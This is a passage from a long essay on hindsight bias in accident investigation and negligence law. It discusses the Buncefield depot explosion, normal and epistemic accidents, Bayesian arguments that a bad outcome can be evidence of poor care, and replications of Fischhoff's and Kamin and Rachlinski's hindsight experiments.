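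The calculation assumes that the defenses fail independently. If one careless contractor maintains all five, they will tend to fail together, and an accident will be much more likely than the owner thinks. A long list of failures may then be good evidence of neglect, if the inquiry shows what they had in common.

A root cause is the factor at which investigators stop looking and which they name as the origin of the accident. Dekker maintains that, philosophically, there is no such thing, because every cause has causes of its own. Investigators still have to stop somewhere. In *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen wrote that they stop when they run out of information, find something familiar that seems a reasonable explanation, or find something they know how to fix.

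Investigators who stop only when they find something fixable will nearly always name a measure that could have prevented the accident. Their finding that it was preventable therefore depends as much on their method as on the accident. The finding may still be true, but even if a high proportion of inquiries reach it, that is poor evidence that most disasters are failures to adopt known precautions.

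For *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) compared how eight accident investigation manuals assume accidents happen, which kinds of factor they cover, and what steps they include. All eight relied on what the researchers call complex linear models, in which several factors combine but causes still lead to effects in a linear sequence. The factors were generally people, technology, organization and information. The researchers concluded that investigators find the causes their model assumes, and that these causes then typically become specific problems to fix. They studied manuals rather than investigations, so their conclusion about what investigators find is partly an inference. The manuals could also share a model because it works reasonably well.

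In a later study (2010), Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 22 accident investigators from different fields in Sweden. Ideally, investigators identify the causes first and then propose remedies for them. The interviews revealed many reasons why this does not happen in practice, most of them closer to the organizational problems that investigators look for in accidents than to faulty reasoning. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", for which a practical remedy was already available, which is close to what Rasmussen described. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget if the aim is to prevent the next accident, but it does harm when readers mistake the preventable cause for the whole explanation or for a finding of fault.

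Hospitals have borrowed root cause analysis from industry, and many people who study it are disappointed with the results. In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Peerally, Carr, Waring and colleagues object to the name itself, which encourages investigators to look for a single cause and tell a simple story. They also describe rushed investigations, findings influenced by relationships and interests within the hospital, and weak remedies such as reminders and retraining. They add that each hospital tends to examine its own incidents separately, so nobody notices that the same thing keeps happening elsewhere. Their worry that hospitals fail to connect data that could prevent further harm differs from Dekker's, which is that investigators connect data that were separate at the time.

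### The Buncefield explosion

On the evening of December 10, 2005, unleaded petrol began to flow by pipeline into Tank 912 at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hemel Hempstead, England. Shortly after 3 a.m. the tank's gauge stuck. An independent switch should have shut off the flow when the tank was full, but it did not work, and some time after 5:20 petrol began to pour from the vents in the roof. It broke into droplets as it fell, and the vapor formed a cloud that drifted beyond the site. At 6:01 the cloud exploded. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days. Nobody died, but the toll might have been much worse if the explosion had not happened early on a Sunday morning.

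According to the initial report (2006) of the independent Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board, safety and planning at fuel depots like Buncefield had rested before the incident on the assumption that escaped fuel would burn in a pool, more or less inside the bund, the wall built around a tank to hold spills. Planners had not considered a huge vapor cloud from a storage tank "sufficiently credible". The operators and regulators had thought about a vapor cloud at Buncefield, but only at the gantry where road tankers loaded, and they judged that it would endanger the neighbors less than a large pool fire.

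Knowing about the explosion makes some earlier decisions look worse than they were. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets a distance around hazardous sites within which the local council must consult it about new buildings. For Buncefield the distance was 250 meters from 1983, 190 meters from 1996 and 185 meters from 2001. The 250 meters was a standard figure that HSE set without studying the site. The 190 meters came from a calculation for Buncefield itself, which used a more pessimistic assumption than before, that fuel from a burst tank would spill over the bund. HSE was refining its estimate, although for a different accident from the one that happened. A critic who knew about the explosion could easily present the same figures as evidence that HSE became less careful while offices went up nearby.

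The force of the Buncefield explosion surprised specialists too, because it exposed a gap in their knowledge. One method in current use predicted pressures of 20 to 50 millibars above normal in the open car parks nearby. The board's best estimate of the actual pressure there was 700 to 1,000 millibars above normal, at least 14 times as much. In 2007, a group of explosion experts advising the board couldn't find a single scenario that explained all the damage, although they suspected that trees and undergrowth along a lane might have sped up the flame.

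In a note to the *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* (2007), the board's chairman, Lord Newton, wrote that the board had at first accepted the common view among British experts that the Buncefield explosion was unprecedented. It soon learned of other explosions of large petrol vapor clouds. The board's initial report lists seven earlier incidents with similarities to Buncefield, from Houston in 1962 to Laem Chabang, Thailand, in 1999. In four of them, at Newark, Naples, Jacksonville and Laem Chabang, an overfilled storage tank had spilled petrol. At Newark, New Jersey, in 1983, between 114 and 379 cubic meters escaped, and the vapor ignited 300 meters away. The Buncefield spill was within that range, at a little over 250 cubic meters.

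The board drew up its table of seven explosions after December 2005, by looking for events that resembled Buncefield, although the table can read like a warning that the oil industry ignored. The board cautioned that three of the seven might not be relevant and that the others might resemble Buncefield only superficially. All seven happened in little or no wind, which lets vapor collect, but someone has to compare the cases to see this. HSE's *Review of vapour cloud explosion incidents* later presented it as an important new conclusion that many large explosions of this kind happen in nil or very low wind. So far, this evidence fits the researchers' account well.

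Even so, most of the sources the board cites for the seven incidents were published before 2005, including a 1993 survey of vapor cloud explosions and a 1999 journal article on explosions at fuel storage sites. An expert looking for explosions that followed the overfilling of a petrol tank could have found these cases in a library. It seems reasonable to expect such a search from an industry with large safety departments and from its regulator, though not from a supervisor on the night shift. No one needed to understand the force of the blast to act on those cases, because the remedy was to stop tanks from overflowing.

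At Buncefield that remedy had been failing for months. HSE and the Environment Agency, which jointly regulate such sites as the "Competent Authority", published *Buncefield* (2011) after the criminal cases ended. *Buncefield* accepts that nobody could reasonably have anticipated how severe the explosion would be, but it also describes "clear signs that the equipment was not fit for purpose". The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times since the end of August 2005, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed it themselves and sometimes called in the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, but nobody established why it stuck.

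The switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. Motherwell's staff thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off, so after a test the lever could drop and disable the switch. The manufacturer understood what the padlock was for but had not explained it clearly. By a strict definition, the padlock was a known precaution, but none of the staff at the depot knew they needed it, so they could not have ignored a warning about it.

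Local rationality explains the conduct of the supervisor on duty that night well. He relied on alarms that the stuck gauge could not set off. His one screen had several tank displays stacked on it, with Tank 912's at or near the back. He and his colleagues could not see how fast fuel was coming through two of the three pipelines, and they did not know that the flow into the tank rose by more than half before the explosion. Richard Booth, a professor of safety hired as a trial expert by Total, which ran the site, adds that the day shift's log had misled the supervisor about which pipeline was filling the tank. In hindsight he should have watched one number on his screen, but at the time he had no reason to think it mattered more than the others.

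Booth goes further, arguing that hindsight bias ran through the prosecution of Total. He thinks the company had taken appropriate steps, and that its managers gave overflows too little attention because people generally believed that an overflow would at worst cause a fire in the bund. He calls confusion over whether an overflow counted as a major accident hazard an important root cause. The regulators, who had shared the belief about bund fires, located the root causes in how the companies managed the site. Each account stops looking for causes at a point convenient for its author, as Rasmussen might have expected, though Booth warns readers that his work for Total may have biased him. In *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident*, Elliott (2017) used another method and found causes at every level from the equipment to corporate management.

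Booth's argument is persuasive about the explosion but much less so about the overflow. He concedes that overflows of flammable liquid are highly undesirable, and that HSE's guidance seems to have counted one as a major accident hazard even if only a bund fire could follow. In the Hand formula, the managers could reasonably have set L, the size of the loss, at the damage from a large petrol fire, which would still be very expensive and might kill people. Finding out why a gauge kept sticking must have cost little by comparison, so it would have been worth doing even if nobody had known that a vapor cloud explosion was possible.

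In 2010 Total pleaded guilty to failing to protect its employees and other people, and a court convicted Hertfordshire Oil Storage, the joint venture that owned the site, of failing to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. The judge spoke of slackness and complacency, and noted that the prosecution had not made cost cutting a major part of its case. Convictions don't rule out the influence of hindsight, since judges and juries also know that the accident happened. Booth thinks Total had good grounds to plead not guilty but gave in because it expected to lose.

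### Accidents with no one's error behind them

Dekker holds that errors have reasons. Two sociologists have made the stronger claim that some accidents would happen even if nobody made a serious error.

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) is about systems whose parts interact in complex ways, so that a fault in one place can affect another that designers and operators thought was unconnected. These systems are also tightly coupled, which means that one step follows another quickly, with little slack and few chances to pause. In such a system, small faults will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the trouble will spread before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

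Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and a light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, which made the accident much worse. Perrow thought that blaming them meant judging them by knowledge they could not have had at the time.

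Andrew Hopkins, who had worked on the Longford inquiry, answered Perrow in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001). In 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's, and operators there had also cut back the cooling. Engineers at the manufacturer urged it to send clearer instructions to its customers, but the instructions did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident. Hopkins concluded that management failures adequately explain the case. If he is right, even the best-known normal accident was at least partly an adoption failure. Perrow's theory might still be true of other accidents, though Hopkins thinks there are few of them. It fits Buncefield badly, because filling a tank is a simple process and nearly three hours passed between the sticking of the gauge and the explosion.

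In *737-Cabriolet* (2011), John Downer points out that engineers can never test a machine under every condition it will meet, so they have to rely on theories and assumptions. Some well-supported assumptions will turn out to be false. He calls the resulting disasters epistemic accidents, and his argument does not depend on complexity. His example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost a large part of its cabin roof over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant. The designers had expected a crack in the fuselage to stop at reinforcing strips and open a small flap, which would let the pressure escape safely. Downer considers that belief reasonable until the accident, but the designers had not foreseen that many tiny cracks along a row of rivets could join up.

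An epistemic accident results purely from a gap in knowledge, and the force of the Buncefield blast is a good candidate for one. In the Aloha case, as at Buncefield, the judgment depends on which precaution one asks about. The NTSB blamed the accident chiefly on the airline's maintenance program, which had failed to find extensive damage to the joints. It also criticized the FAA for not requiring inspection of all the joints that Boeing had proposed to inspect. So the designers may have made no error even though the people who maintained the aircraft did. Downer's argument makes it likely that some accidents are epistemic, but we can't use it to identify them in advance. Someone still has to judge after the accident whether an assumption was reasonable, which brings back the usual problems of hindsight.

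### Whether the view excuses everyone

Critics say that Dekker and his colleagues can excuse anyone. Advice that Booth repeats from Andrew Hale, another professor, shows the danger. Hale keeps analyzing an accident until he feels that he too would have made the decision that proved wrong. This helps investigators who are too quick to condemn, but someone who followed it to the letter could never conclude that a person had been careless, because they would keep analyzing until they felt they would have done the same.

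The usual reply is that explaining conduct differs from approving it. Dekker wants to know why an action made sense because the answer indicates what to change. If an airline dismisses a pilot but keeps the confusing display, the next pilot will face it too. Woods and Cook add that blame conflicts with learning, which depends on people being open about weak points. An employer or a court can still hear the explanation and decide that a competent person would have acted differently.

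This is a good reply for people at the controls, but it is less convincing for managers who had time and written advice. Dekker's account of the cockpit depends on pilots having many tasks at once and only seconds for each, so that what later looks like a decision was hardly one at the time. Stockton Rush had more than five years between Kohnen's letter and the Titan's last dive. At Buncefield, people knew in early April 2004 that the earlier high-level switch on Tank 912 was not working, yet the depot kept using the tank and did not fit a new switch until July 1. Booth says that managers at the depot were under intense pressure to finish a safety report while dealing with an emergency at another site. That might excuse problems lasting a month, but hardly a fault that recurred every week from August to December.

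It is easy to read too much into written advice. In 2004 auditors told the depot that people who supervise contractors should be competent to do so, and more expert where the contract carried more risk. The Competent Authority says that little if anything followed, but Booth says that the company reviewed the audits thoroughly and acted on them. The advice doesn't mention padlocks or gauges, and it seems prophetic mainly because we now know which contractor misunderstood the switch. There is better evidence of a warning from one of the supervisors, who asked for a back-up switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable. He had connected the fault with the danger before the explosion, so the connection did not depend on an investigator's hindsight.

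Dekker's version of the principle is also too broad. He writes that what people do makes sense to them because otherwise they would not do it. That is true of every deliberate act, including Rush's refusal to have his vessel certified, so it can't separate a reasonable decision from a reckless one. Woods and Cook's version is more useful because it directs attention to what a person knew, noticed and wanted, all of which an investigator can check. When the person is a manager, the investigator can also check how they came to know so little. The board of Hertfordshire Oil Storage met twice a year and never examined the safety report that a contractor had written in the company's name. The directors' confidence in the site was locally rational, given what they knew, but they had the authority to find out more and years to do so.

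## The view that a bad outcome is fair evidence of poor care

Some philosophers, psychologists and legal scholars argue that when investigators cannot find out directly how careful the people in charge were, the disaster is evidence of it, and that part of what psychologists call hindsight bias is sound reasoning. At Buncefield an investigator could find out how often the directors met and which reports they had not examined. After many disasters this is impossible because the people in charge have died, have forgotten what they did, or will not talk on legal advice.

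Baron and Hershey, who ran the bypass experiment, accept a version of this view when the decision maker knew more than the judge does. In the extreme case, someone who knows only that a space shuttle crashed can reasonably start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly. In a later article, *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992), they extended the point to decision makers who should have known more than the judge, though they called the outcome an imperfect indicator.

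Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that inferring poor care from a bad outcome is a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. Careless decisions tend to end badly, but a bad ending doesn't prove carelessness, just as a wet street doesn't prove that it rained. This is a fair objection to anyone who relies on the outcome alone. A judge who also knows how common carelessness is, and how often careful people have disasters, can work out how strongly the outcome suggests carelessness.

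### The careless operator

Suppose 100,000 operators run similar plants and 10% of them are careless. A careless operator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, and a careful one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. In an average year, the 10,000 careless operators have 10 disasters and the 90,000 careful ones have 9. After a disaster, the probability that the operator was careless is 10/19, or about 53%. If carelessness only doubles the chance of a disaster, the careless operators have 2 disasters and the careful ones still have 9, so the probability is 2/11, or about 18%.

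The same calculation works with odds:

odds of carelessness after the disaster = odds before × (careless rate ÷ careful rate)

Suppose the odds of poor care are 1 to 9 before the outcome is known. A disaster multiplies those odds by the ratio of the disaster rate under poor care to the rate under good care. How much the odds change therefore depends on how strongly care reduces the risk, however rare the disaster is.

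| Careless rate ÷ careful rate | Probability of carelessness after a disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 200 | 96% |

The last row matches an example in Pelled's draft paper *Tort Liability, Court Errors and Rational Hindsight Bias*. In the example, which is modeled on the Texas City explosion, a refinery has a 0.1% chance of exploding if the company invests properly in safety and a 20% chance if it does not. Other evidence makes it 90% likely that the company invested properly. After an explosion, a court should be 96% sure that it did not. These figures are invented, and an inquiry will seldom have a measured ratio to use instead.

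For Warden Cupp the ratio was probably close to 1. If even a careful warden can't tell which prisoners will run, an escape is hardly evidence that he was careless. Perrow and Downer believe that some technologies also have accidents despite good care. Hopkins thinks good management prevents most such accidents, so he can treat each one as much stronger evidence of poor management.

A 53% probability that an operator was careless is a good reason to investigate, because an inspector who visits plants after disasters will find careless operators about five times as often as one who visits at random. But it is a poor reason to convict, since 9 of every 19 operators with a disaster were careful. It also does not show that care would have prevented the disaster. If the 10,000 careless operators had been careful, they would still have had one disaster a year, so care would have prevented 9 of the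 19 disasters, or 47%. When carelessness only doubles the rate, care would have prevented 1 in 11 disasters.

If the initial 10% comes from earlier inquiries, hindsight may already have inflated it, because the investigators knew that disasters had occurred.

### Whether the danger was visible

An operator who neglects maintenance raises the risk of many kinds of accident, including some that nobody yet understands. So after an accident, the operator may well have been careless even if nobody could have foreseen that particular danger.

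*Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) is a legal scholar's reply to colleagues who write about hindsight bias. Sanchirico thinks an outcome is legitimate evidence of what people knew if they may have been in a position to know the risk and are now unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. For example, an accident involving a product raises the judge's estimate of how dangerous the product was. The manufacturer's beliefs are probably related to the real danger, so the judge should also raise the estimate of how dangerous the manufacturer believed the product to be.

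He illustrates this with two urns, one holding 75 red balls and 25 black, the other the reverse. An experimenter picks one by tossing a coin, privately shows one group a ball from it, and puts the ball back. A second group, which did not see the ball, should think it 50% likely that it was red. Then the experimenter draws a red ball in front of everyone. The urn is now 75% likely to be the mostly red one, and the second group should revise its estimate of what the first group saw to

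0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5%

If the mostly red urn stands for a dangerous product and the public red ball for an accident, the accident is evidence, though weak, that the insiders had seen a warning sign. One red ball leaves a 25% chance that the urn is mostly black, so even if the insiders had drawn enough balls to know which urn it was, the probability that they knew of the danger would be only 75%.

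### Hedden's argument

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, defends the inference more generally. Call the event H and the person under judgment A, and let ES(H) be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which A's evidence supported H beforehand. On one of his two definitions, a judge shows hindsight bias when

E[ES(H) | H] > E[ES(H)]

Learning that the event happened raises the judge's estimate of how strongly A's evidence supported it. Hedden gives two independent arguments that this is often rational.

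The argument from unseen evidence runs as follows:

1. The judge does not have all of A's evidence.
2. Evidence is more likely to point toward the truth than away from it.
3. So the fact that H happened makes it more likely that the evidence the judge hasn't seen supported H.

Hedden's example is a juror who has to decide whether a railroad should have expected a derailment. The juror may have read expert testimony and an official declaration that the track was hazardous, but a longtime employee has seen things that no briefing can convey. Hedden thinks that denying the second premise leads toward doubting everything.

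The premise is reasonable in general but less reliable for disasters that people try to prevent. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 plants have a fault that will cause a disaster unless someone repairs it. The fault shows clear signs in 80 of the 100, and operators repair 76 of those 80 but none of the other 20. That leaves 24 disasters, 4 of them with clear signs. Learning of a disaster should raise the probability of clear signs from 8% (80 of 1,000) to 17% (4 of 24), as Hedden would expect, but the odds are still five to one against. If operators repair 79 of the 80, only 1 of the 21 disasters (5%) had clear signs, so a disaster becomes evidence that there were none. Hedden allows for exceptions of this sort, though his own example is a demon who plants misleading evidence.

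His argument from uncertain support applies even to a judge who has the whole file:

1. Someone who has all the evidence can still be unsure how strongly it supports H.
2. Learning that the evidence strongly supports H would make such a person more confident of H.
3. Whenever one claim raises the probability of another, the second also raises the probability of the first.
4. So learning H should make the person more confident that the evidence strongly supported it.

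Suppose you can't remember which of two formulas correctly gives the risk of a rare cancer after exposure to a chemical. One gives a probability of 0.999 and the other 0.001. If you then learn that an exposed person got the cancer, you should be almost certain that the first formula is correct. Hedden and Dorst (2021), in *(Almost) All Evidence is Higher-Order Evidence*, argue that nearly all evidence is, in part, evidence of this kind, about what it is rational to think given one's evidence.

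The more unsure a judge was about the probability, the more the outcome should shift the estimate. A judge who thinks the evidence supported a derailment probability of either 30% or 40%, and considers the two equally likely, has an average estimate of 35%. Learning that the train derailed should raise that only to 35.7%. A judge who considers 10% and 60% equally likely also starts at 35% but should go up to 53%. That roughly doubles the odds, which is about the size of the shift Fischhoff found. His participants may well have been that unsure, since one of his passages was about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. A professional accident investigator should have a narrower range and so less excuse for a large shift.

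Hedden doubts the objection that a perfectly rational judge would always be certain what the evidence supports. He argues that a perfect reasoner who may have taken a drug that causes unnoticed mistakes should not be certain even of a correct proof. Even if perfect rationality does require such certainty, he adds, ordinary people don't have it and should still learn from outcomes. He accepts that people can change their judgments too much after learning an outcome, or change them to protect their self-esteem.

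### When the judge already knows what the decision maker knew

All these inferences depend on the judge not knowing something. If the operator's logs show exactly what care the plant received, the disaster adds no evidence about that care. Sanchirico makes the same point about what the defendant knew, treating the outcome as a stand-in that has no further value once a court can establish that knowledge by other means. A judge may still be unsure what risk the evidence supported, but has little reason to be when someone has stated the probability.

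Psychologists can therefore test for error by removing the ignorance. In *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, Gerken (2024) replies to Hedden that many of them do. Gerken maintains that researchers often recognize the principles behind Hedden's argument and design their studies around them, so there is still ample evidence of real bias.

Baron and Hershey asked 40 people to rate decisions about gambles on a scale from 30 to −30. A fair roulette wheel determined each result, and the participants knew that the decision maker had no more relevant information than they did. One man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. The participants rated his decision 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Nobody can foresee where a fair wheel will stop, so his loss was not evidence that he had overlooked anything.

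In another of their experiments, the outcome led people to prefer the worse decision. A student draws cards for himself and a partner, and each red card wins them $20 apiece. He draws first from a deck with an unknown mix of colors, then switches to a deck that is half red. If his first card was red, switching is a mistake, because he now has reason to think the unknown deck is mostly red. If it was black, he is right to switch. But when both draws won, 13 participants became more willing to let him choose for them and 1 became less willing. When both lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

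Sanchirico doubts that these experiments removed all the hidden information. Participants could imagine that a physician knew more about the patient than the statistics showed, or that the student understood probability better than they did. He raises a similar objection to a well-known drawbridge experiment, in which the bridge's owner might have known more than the mock jurors. These doubts are reasonable, but they don't explain the roulette result.

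Levy (2015), a moral philosopher, suggests in *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* that we evolved to treat harm as a rough sign of someone's state of mind because people hide their motives, and that we still do so even when we know all the facts. In his example, two equally reckless drunk drivers skid on the same kind of ice. One hits only a tree, and the other also hits a child. Most of us want to blame the second driver more. Levy admits that his account is somewhat speculative. He advises letting better evidence of a person's state of mind override the harm, which would also be a sensible rule for an inquiry.

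### The inference in court

In American law, the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that negligence ordinarily causes, such as a car running off the road. The more effective the precautions against such an accident are, the stronger the inference is.

Pelled points out that a court can reason correctly and still create bad incentives. Suppose equally accurate methods measure two cars at 66 miles an hour in a 65 zone, one on an ordinary day and one just before a crash. Because speed contributes to crashes, the second car is more likely to have really been speeding. But drivers who know that courts reason this way will expect a court to overestimate their speed after any crash, and may drive more slowly than is worth the time. In Pelled's model, inferring poor care from a bad outcome instead improves incentives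 where precautions are very effective, because uncertain proof would otherwise let companies get away with too little care.

Sanchirico and Hedden both worry about attempts to correct hindsight bias in jurors. Sanchirico argues that if jurors give too little weight to a bad outcome as legitimate evidence of poor care, their hindsight bias may make up for this, and removing it would make verdicts worse. This is possible, but he offers no evidence that the two errors are of similar size.

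### How much of the dispute is verbal

Hedden calls any upward shift hindsight bias, justified or not, but most psychologists use "bias" to mean a mistake. If we call the whole change a shift and only the unjustified part a bias, Hedden agrees with Baron and Hershey that outsiders should often shift somewhat and that people can shift too much.

They also use the term for different judgments. Of the three components that Roese and Vohs distinguish, Hedden's argument mainly concerns how likely the evidence made the event, and it does not directly cover distorted memory. *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias*, an online essay, extends the defense to people who are unsure what they used to think but trust their own judgment. When the event happens, they should raise their estimate of how much they expected it. A commenter objected that the earlier probability is fixed, which is true, but a person's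 guess about it can reasonably change. The guess may still be wrong, as the written estimates showed in the study of Nixon's trips, and an inquiry that has such a record should use it instead of a guess.

"Bad decision" is ambiguous too, since it can mean a decision that ended badly. Baron and Hershey considered whether their participants had understood it that way. They asked eight people from the bypass study whether the outcome should affect their ratings. Seven said it should not, yet the outcome had affected their ratings as a group, which was a mistake by their own standard and not just a choice of words.

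The size of the unjustified shift in real cases is a factual question. *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* (2021) holds that distortions in criminal law are probably considerable, while Wittlin, in *Hindsight Evidence*, emphasizes that bad outcomes can be useful evidence of bad decisions. Both may be right, because courts differ in how much they know about a defendant's conduct apart from the result. Inferring poor care from a bad outcome is most useful just after a disaster, when investigators know little else. Once they have read the files and interviewed the staff, the outcome should add little to the evidence they already have.

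## Experiments on judging a precaution after the outcome is known

To test whether people can set a known outcome aside, psychologists give two groups the same file but tell only one of them the outcome. The group that knows the outcome is called the hindsight group, and the other is the foresight group. If the researchers assign people to the groups at random, a difference in their judgments too large to be due to chance must come from knowing the outcome. Other experiments, like the study of Nixon's trips, ask people to recall their own earlier estimates. Comparing two groups is more like an inquiry, because an inquiry's members usually made no estimate before the disaster.

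### Fischhoff's three experiments

For experiments published in 1975, Fischhoff wrote short passages about events his participants were unlikely to know: the war between the British and the Gurkhas, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967 and two psychotherapy cases. Each passage had four possible outcomes. In the first experiment, one group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one outcome as the true one, with a different outcome for each group, so three of these four groups were told something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

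On average, the foresight group gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning the war, which they won. People who had read that the British won put the chance at 57.2%. The effect also appeared when the report was false. The foresight group gave a stalemate followed by a peace settlement a 12.3% chance, while people who believed it had happened gave it 27.0%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, the hindsight group gave the reported outcome a higher average probability. The increase ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points and averaged 10.8. Only 2.1% of the answers in the hindsight groups put the reported outcome at 100%, so a judge who sets P to 1 in the Hand formula is making an unusually large error.

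The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage about the war said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. One foresight group rated the sentence's relevance at 4.28 on a seven-point scale. People who thought the British had won rated it 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11.

In the second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Knowing the outcome still shifted their answers by an average of 9.2 points, not significantly less than in the first experiment. In the third, 94 students had to guess how other students, who had not known the outcome, had answered. An inquiry makes a similar guess when it describes what the engineers of the time must have thought. Students who did not know the outcome guessed that the others had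 given the Gurkhas a 24.5% chance of victory, close to the 23.5% that a foresight group in the first experiment had actually given. Students who believed that the Gurkhas had won guessed 42.6%. Over all the passages, knowing the outcome raised these guesses by 8.7 points.

Most groups had only about 20 people. The second experiment had no foresight group, so Fischhoff compared its results with those of the first. For the war passage, two of the four comparisons in the second experiment went in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Fischhoff could see no reason for this except sampling error, which is plausible with groups of that size. Still, the original evidence was less uniform than summaries of it suggest.

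### Larger samples

Researchers compare experiments that use different scales by means of a number called d:

d = (average of hindsight group − average of foresight group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary around their group's average. If it is 20 percentage points, a shift of 12 points gives a d of 0.60. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.60 means that the average member of the hindsight group gives a higher estimate than about 73% of the foresight group. If knowing the outcome had no effect, the figure would be 50%.

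*Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect size (d) of 0.60. It also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff, in which people read how scientists had designed a study and judged how likely a given result was to recur. People told that the result occurred tend to find it less surprising, and more likely to recur, than people who only imagine it. The repeat of the 1977 experiment had 608 participants and an average d of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, an entry in a public record of replication attempts.

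A Brazilian study, *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study* (Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo, 2025), had a different result. It ran the same Fischhoff experiment with 431 people and found no significant difference between foresight and hindsight. An analysis of all the comparisons combined, which was not planned in advance, gave a d of 0.12, meaning that the average member of the hindsight group exceeds only 55% of the foresight group.

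Seda and colleagues report an interval of 0.07 to 0.37 for this estimate of 0.12. The interval looks like a mistake, because it should be nearly symmetrical and 0.12 is much closer to the lower end. If both ends are right, the estimate should be about 0.22, and the study found a small bias. If the estimate and the upper end are right, the lower end should be about −0.13, and the data are compatible with no bias. In either case, 0.60 is well above the interval.

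Sample size probably doesn't explain the gap between the two replications. If Seda and colleagues had divided their participants equally among five groups of about 86 people, a comparison of two groups would detect a true d of 0.60 about 97% of the time. The Brazilian researchers had planned to adapt Fischhoff's passages for local readers, and adapting them may have weakened the effect, but nobody has tested that explanation.

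FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful and two failed replications of Fischhoff's paper. The failures are the study by Seda and colleagues and a 2024 work by Pinto. Both added measures of depression to Fischhoff's experiment, and the sentence FORRT quotes for Pinto's result is almost word for word the one in Seda and colleagues' abstract. The two very probably report the same project, and perhaps the same participants. Until someone shows that the samples were separate, it is safer to count one success and one failure.

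### The bridge experiment

Fischhoff's passages were not about precautions. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the judgment that a jury makes in a negligence case, and they chose figures that make the Hand formula easy to apply. Their participants were 76 Stanford undergraduates, who watched slides and listened to a recording of about half an hour. The story, which resembles a real case from 1964, concerned a new drawbridge in the city of Duluth. In winter, ice or loose boats could lodge under the bridge and dam the river. An operator on duty all winter could raise the bridge and clear the blockage, at a cost of $100,000 a year. A flood would cause $1,000,000 of damage. Under the Hand formula, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a flood that he could prevent is greater than

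$100,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 10%

The recording told the participants to decide by this figure.

The foresight group heard the case as a planning hearing before the bridge's first winter, while the others heard it as a trial. In the trial version, the city had not hired an operator, and in March a barge had broken loose and lodged under the bridge with large blocks of ice, causing a flood that damaged a bakery. Actors read almost the same testimony in both versions. A meteorologist said that the river had reached dangerous levels in 5 of the last 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. A civil engineer warned that debris under the bridge could cause a flood, and a city official called him overzealous. The current dock inspector had seen no boat break loose in winter in ten years. A retired inspector remembered four or five in 40 years but could not recall any particular occasion.

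In the foresight group, which considered the decision at a hearing, 6 of 25 people (24%) would have hired the operator. In the ordinary trial group, 15 of 26 (57.7%) found the city negligent for not hiring one. A third group of 25, whose judge warned them about hindsight, gave almost the same verdicts as the ordinary trial group.

The groups were small, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The difference between 24% and 57.7% is about 34 points, with a rough 95% interval of 8 to 59 points.

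The verdicts also changed much more than the estimates behind them. Kamin and Rachlinski report separate averages for people who wanted the operator and people who did not. Combined, these put the average estimate of the yearly chance of a flood at about 9.1% in the foresight group and 12.9% in the two trial groups together. The odds rose by roughly half, less than in Fischhoff's first experiment, but the 10% threshold lay between the two averages. Even if knowing the outcome doubled the odds, it would change the verdict only for people whose foresight estimate would have been between about 5.3% and 10%. If the operator had cost $500,000 a year, the threshold would have been 50%, and a shift from 9% to 13% would have changed few verdicts. The experiment therefore shows that a moderate bias can change many verdicts when the precaution is nearly worth its cost. It is weak evidence about cases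 in which the precaution is clearly worth its cost or clearly not.

The individual estimates are weak evidence. Fourteen of the 76 students answered 5% and eleven answered 15%. The trial groups gave only slightly higher estimates than the foresight group among people who favored the operator, and slightly lower estimates among those who did not. Kamin and Rachlinski think participants may have decided whether the chance was above or below 10% and then picked a number on that side. They concede that participants might instead have decided who was at fault and picked a number to justify that verdict, in which case the flood changed how participants felt about the city.

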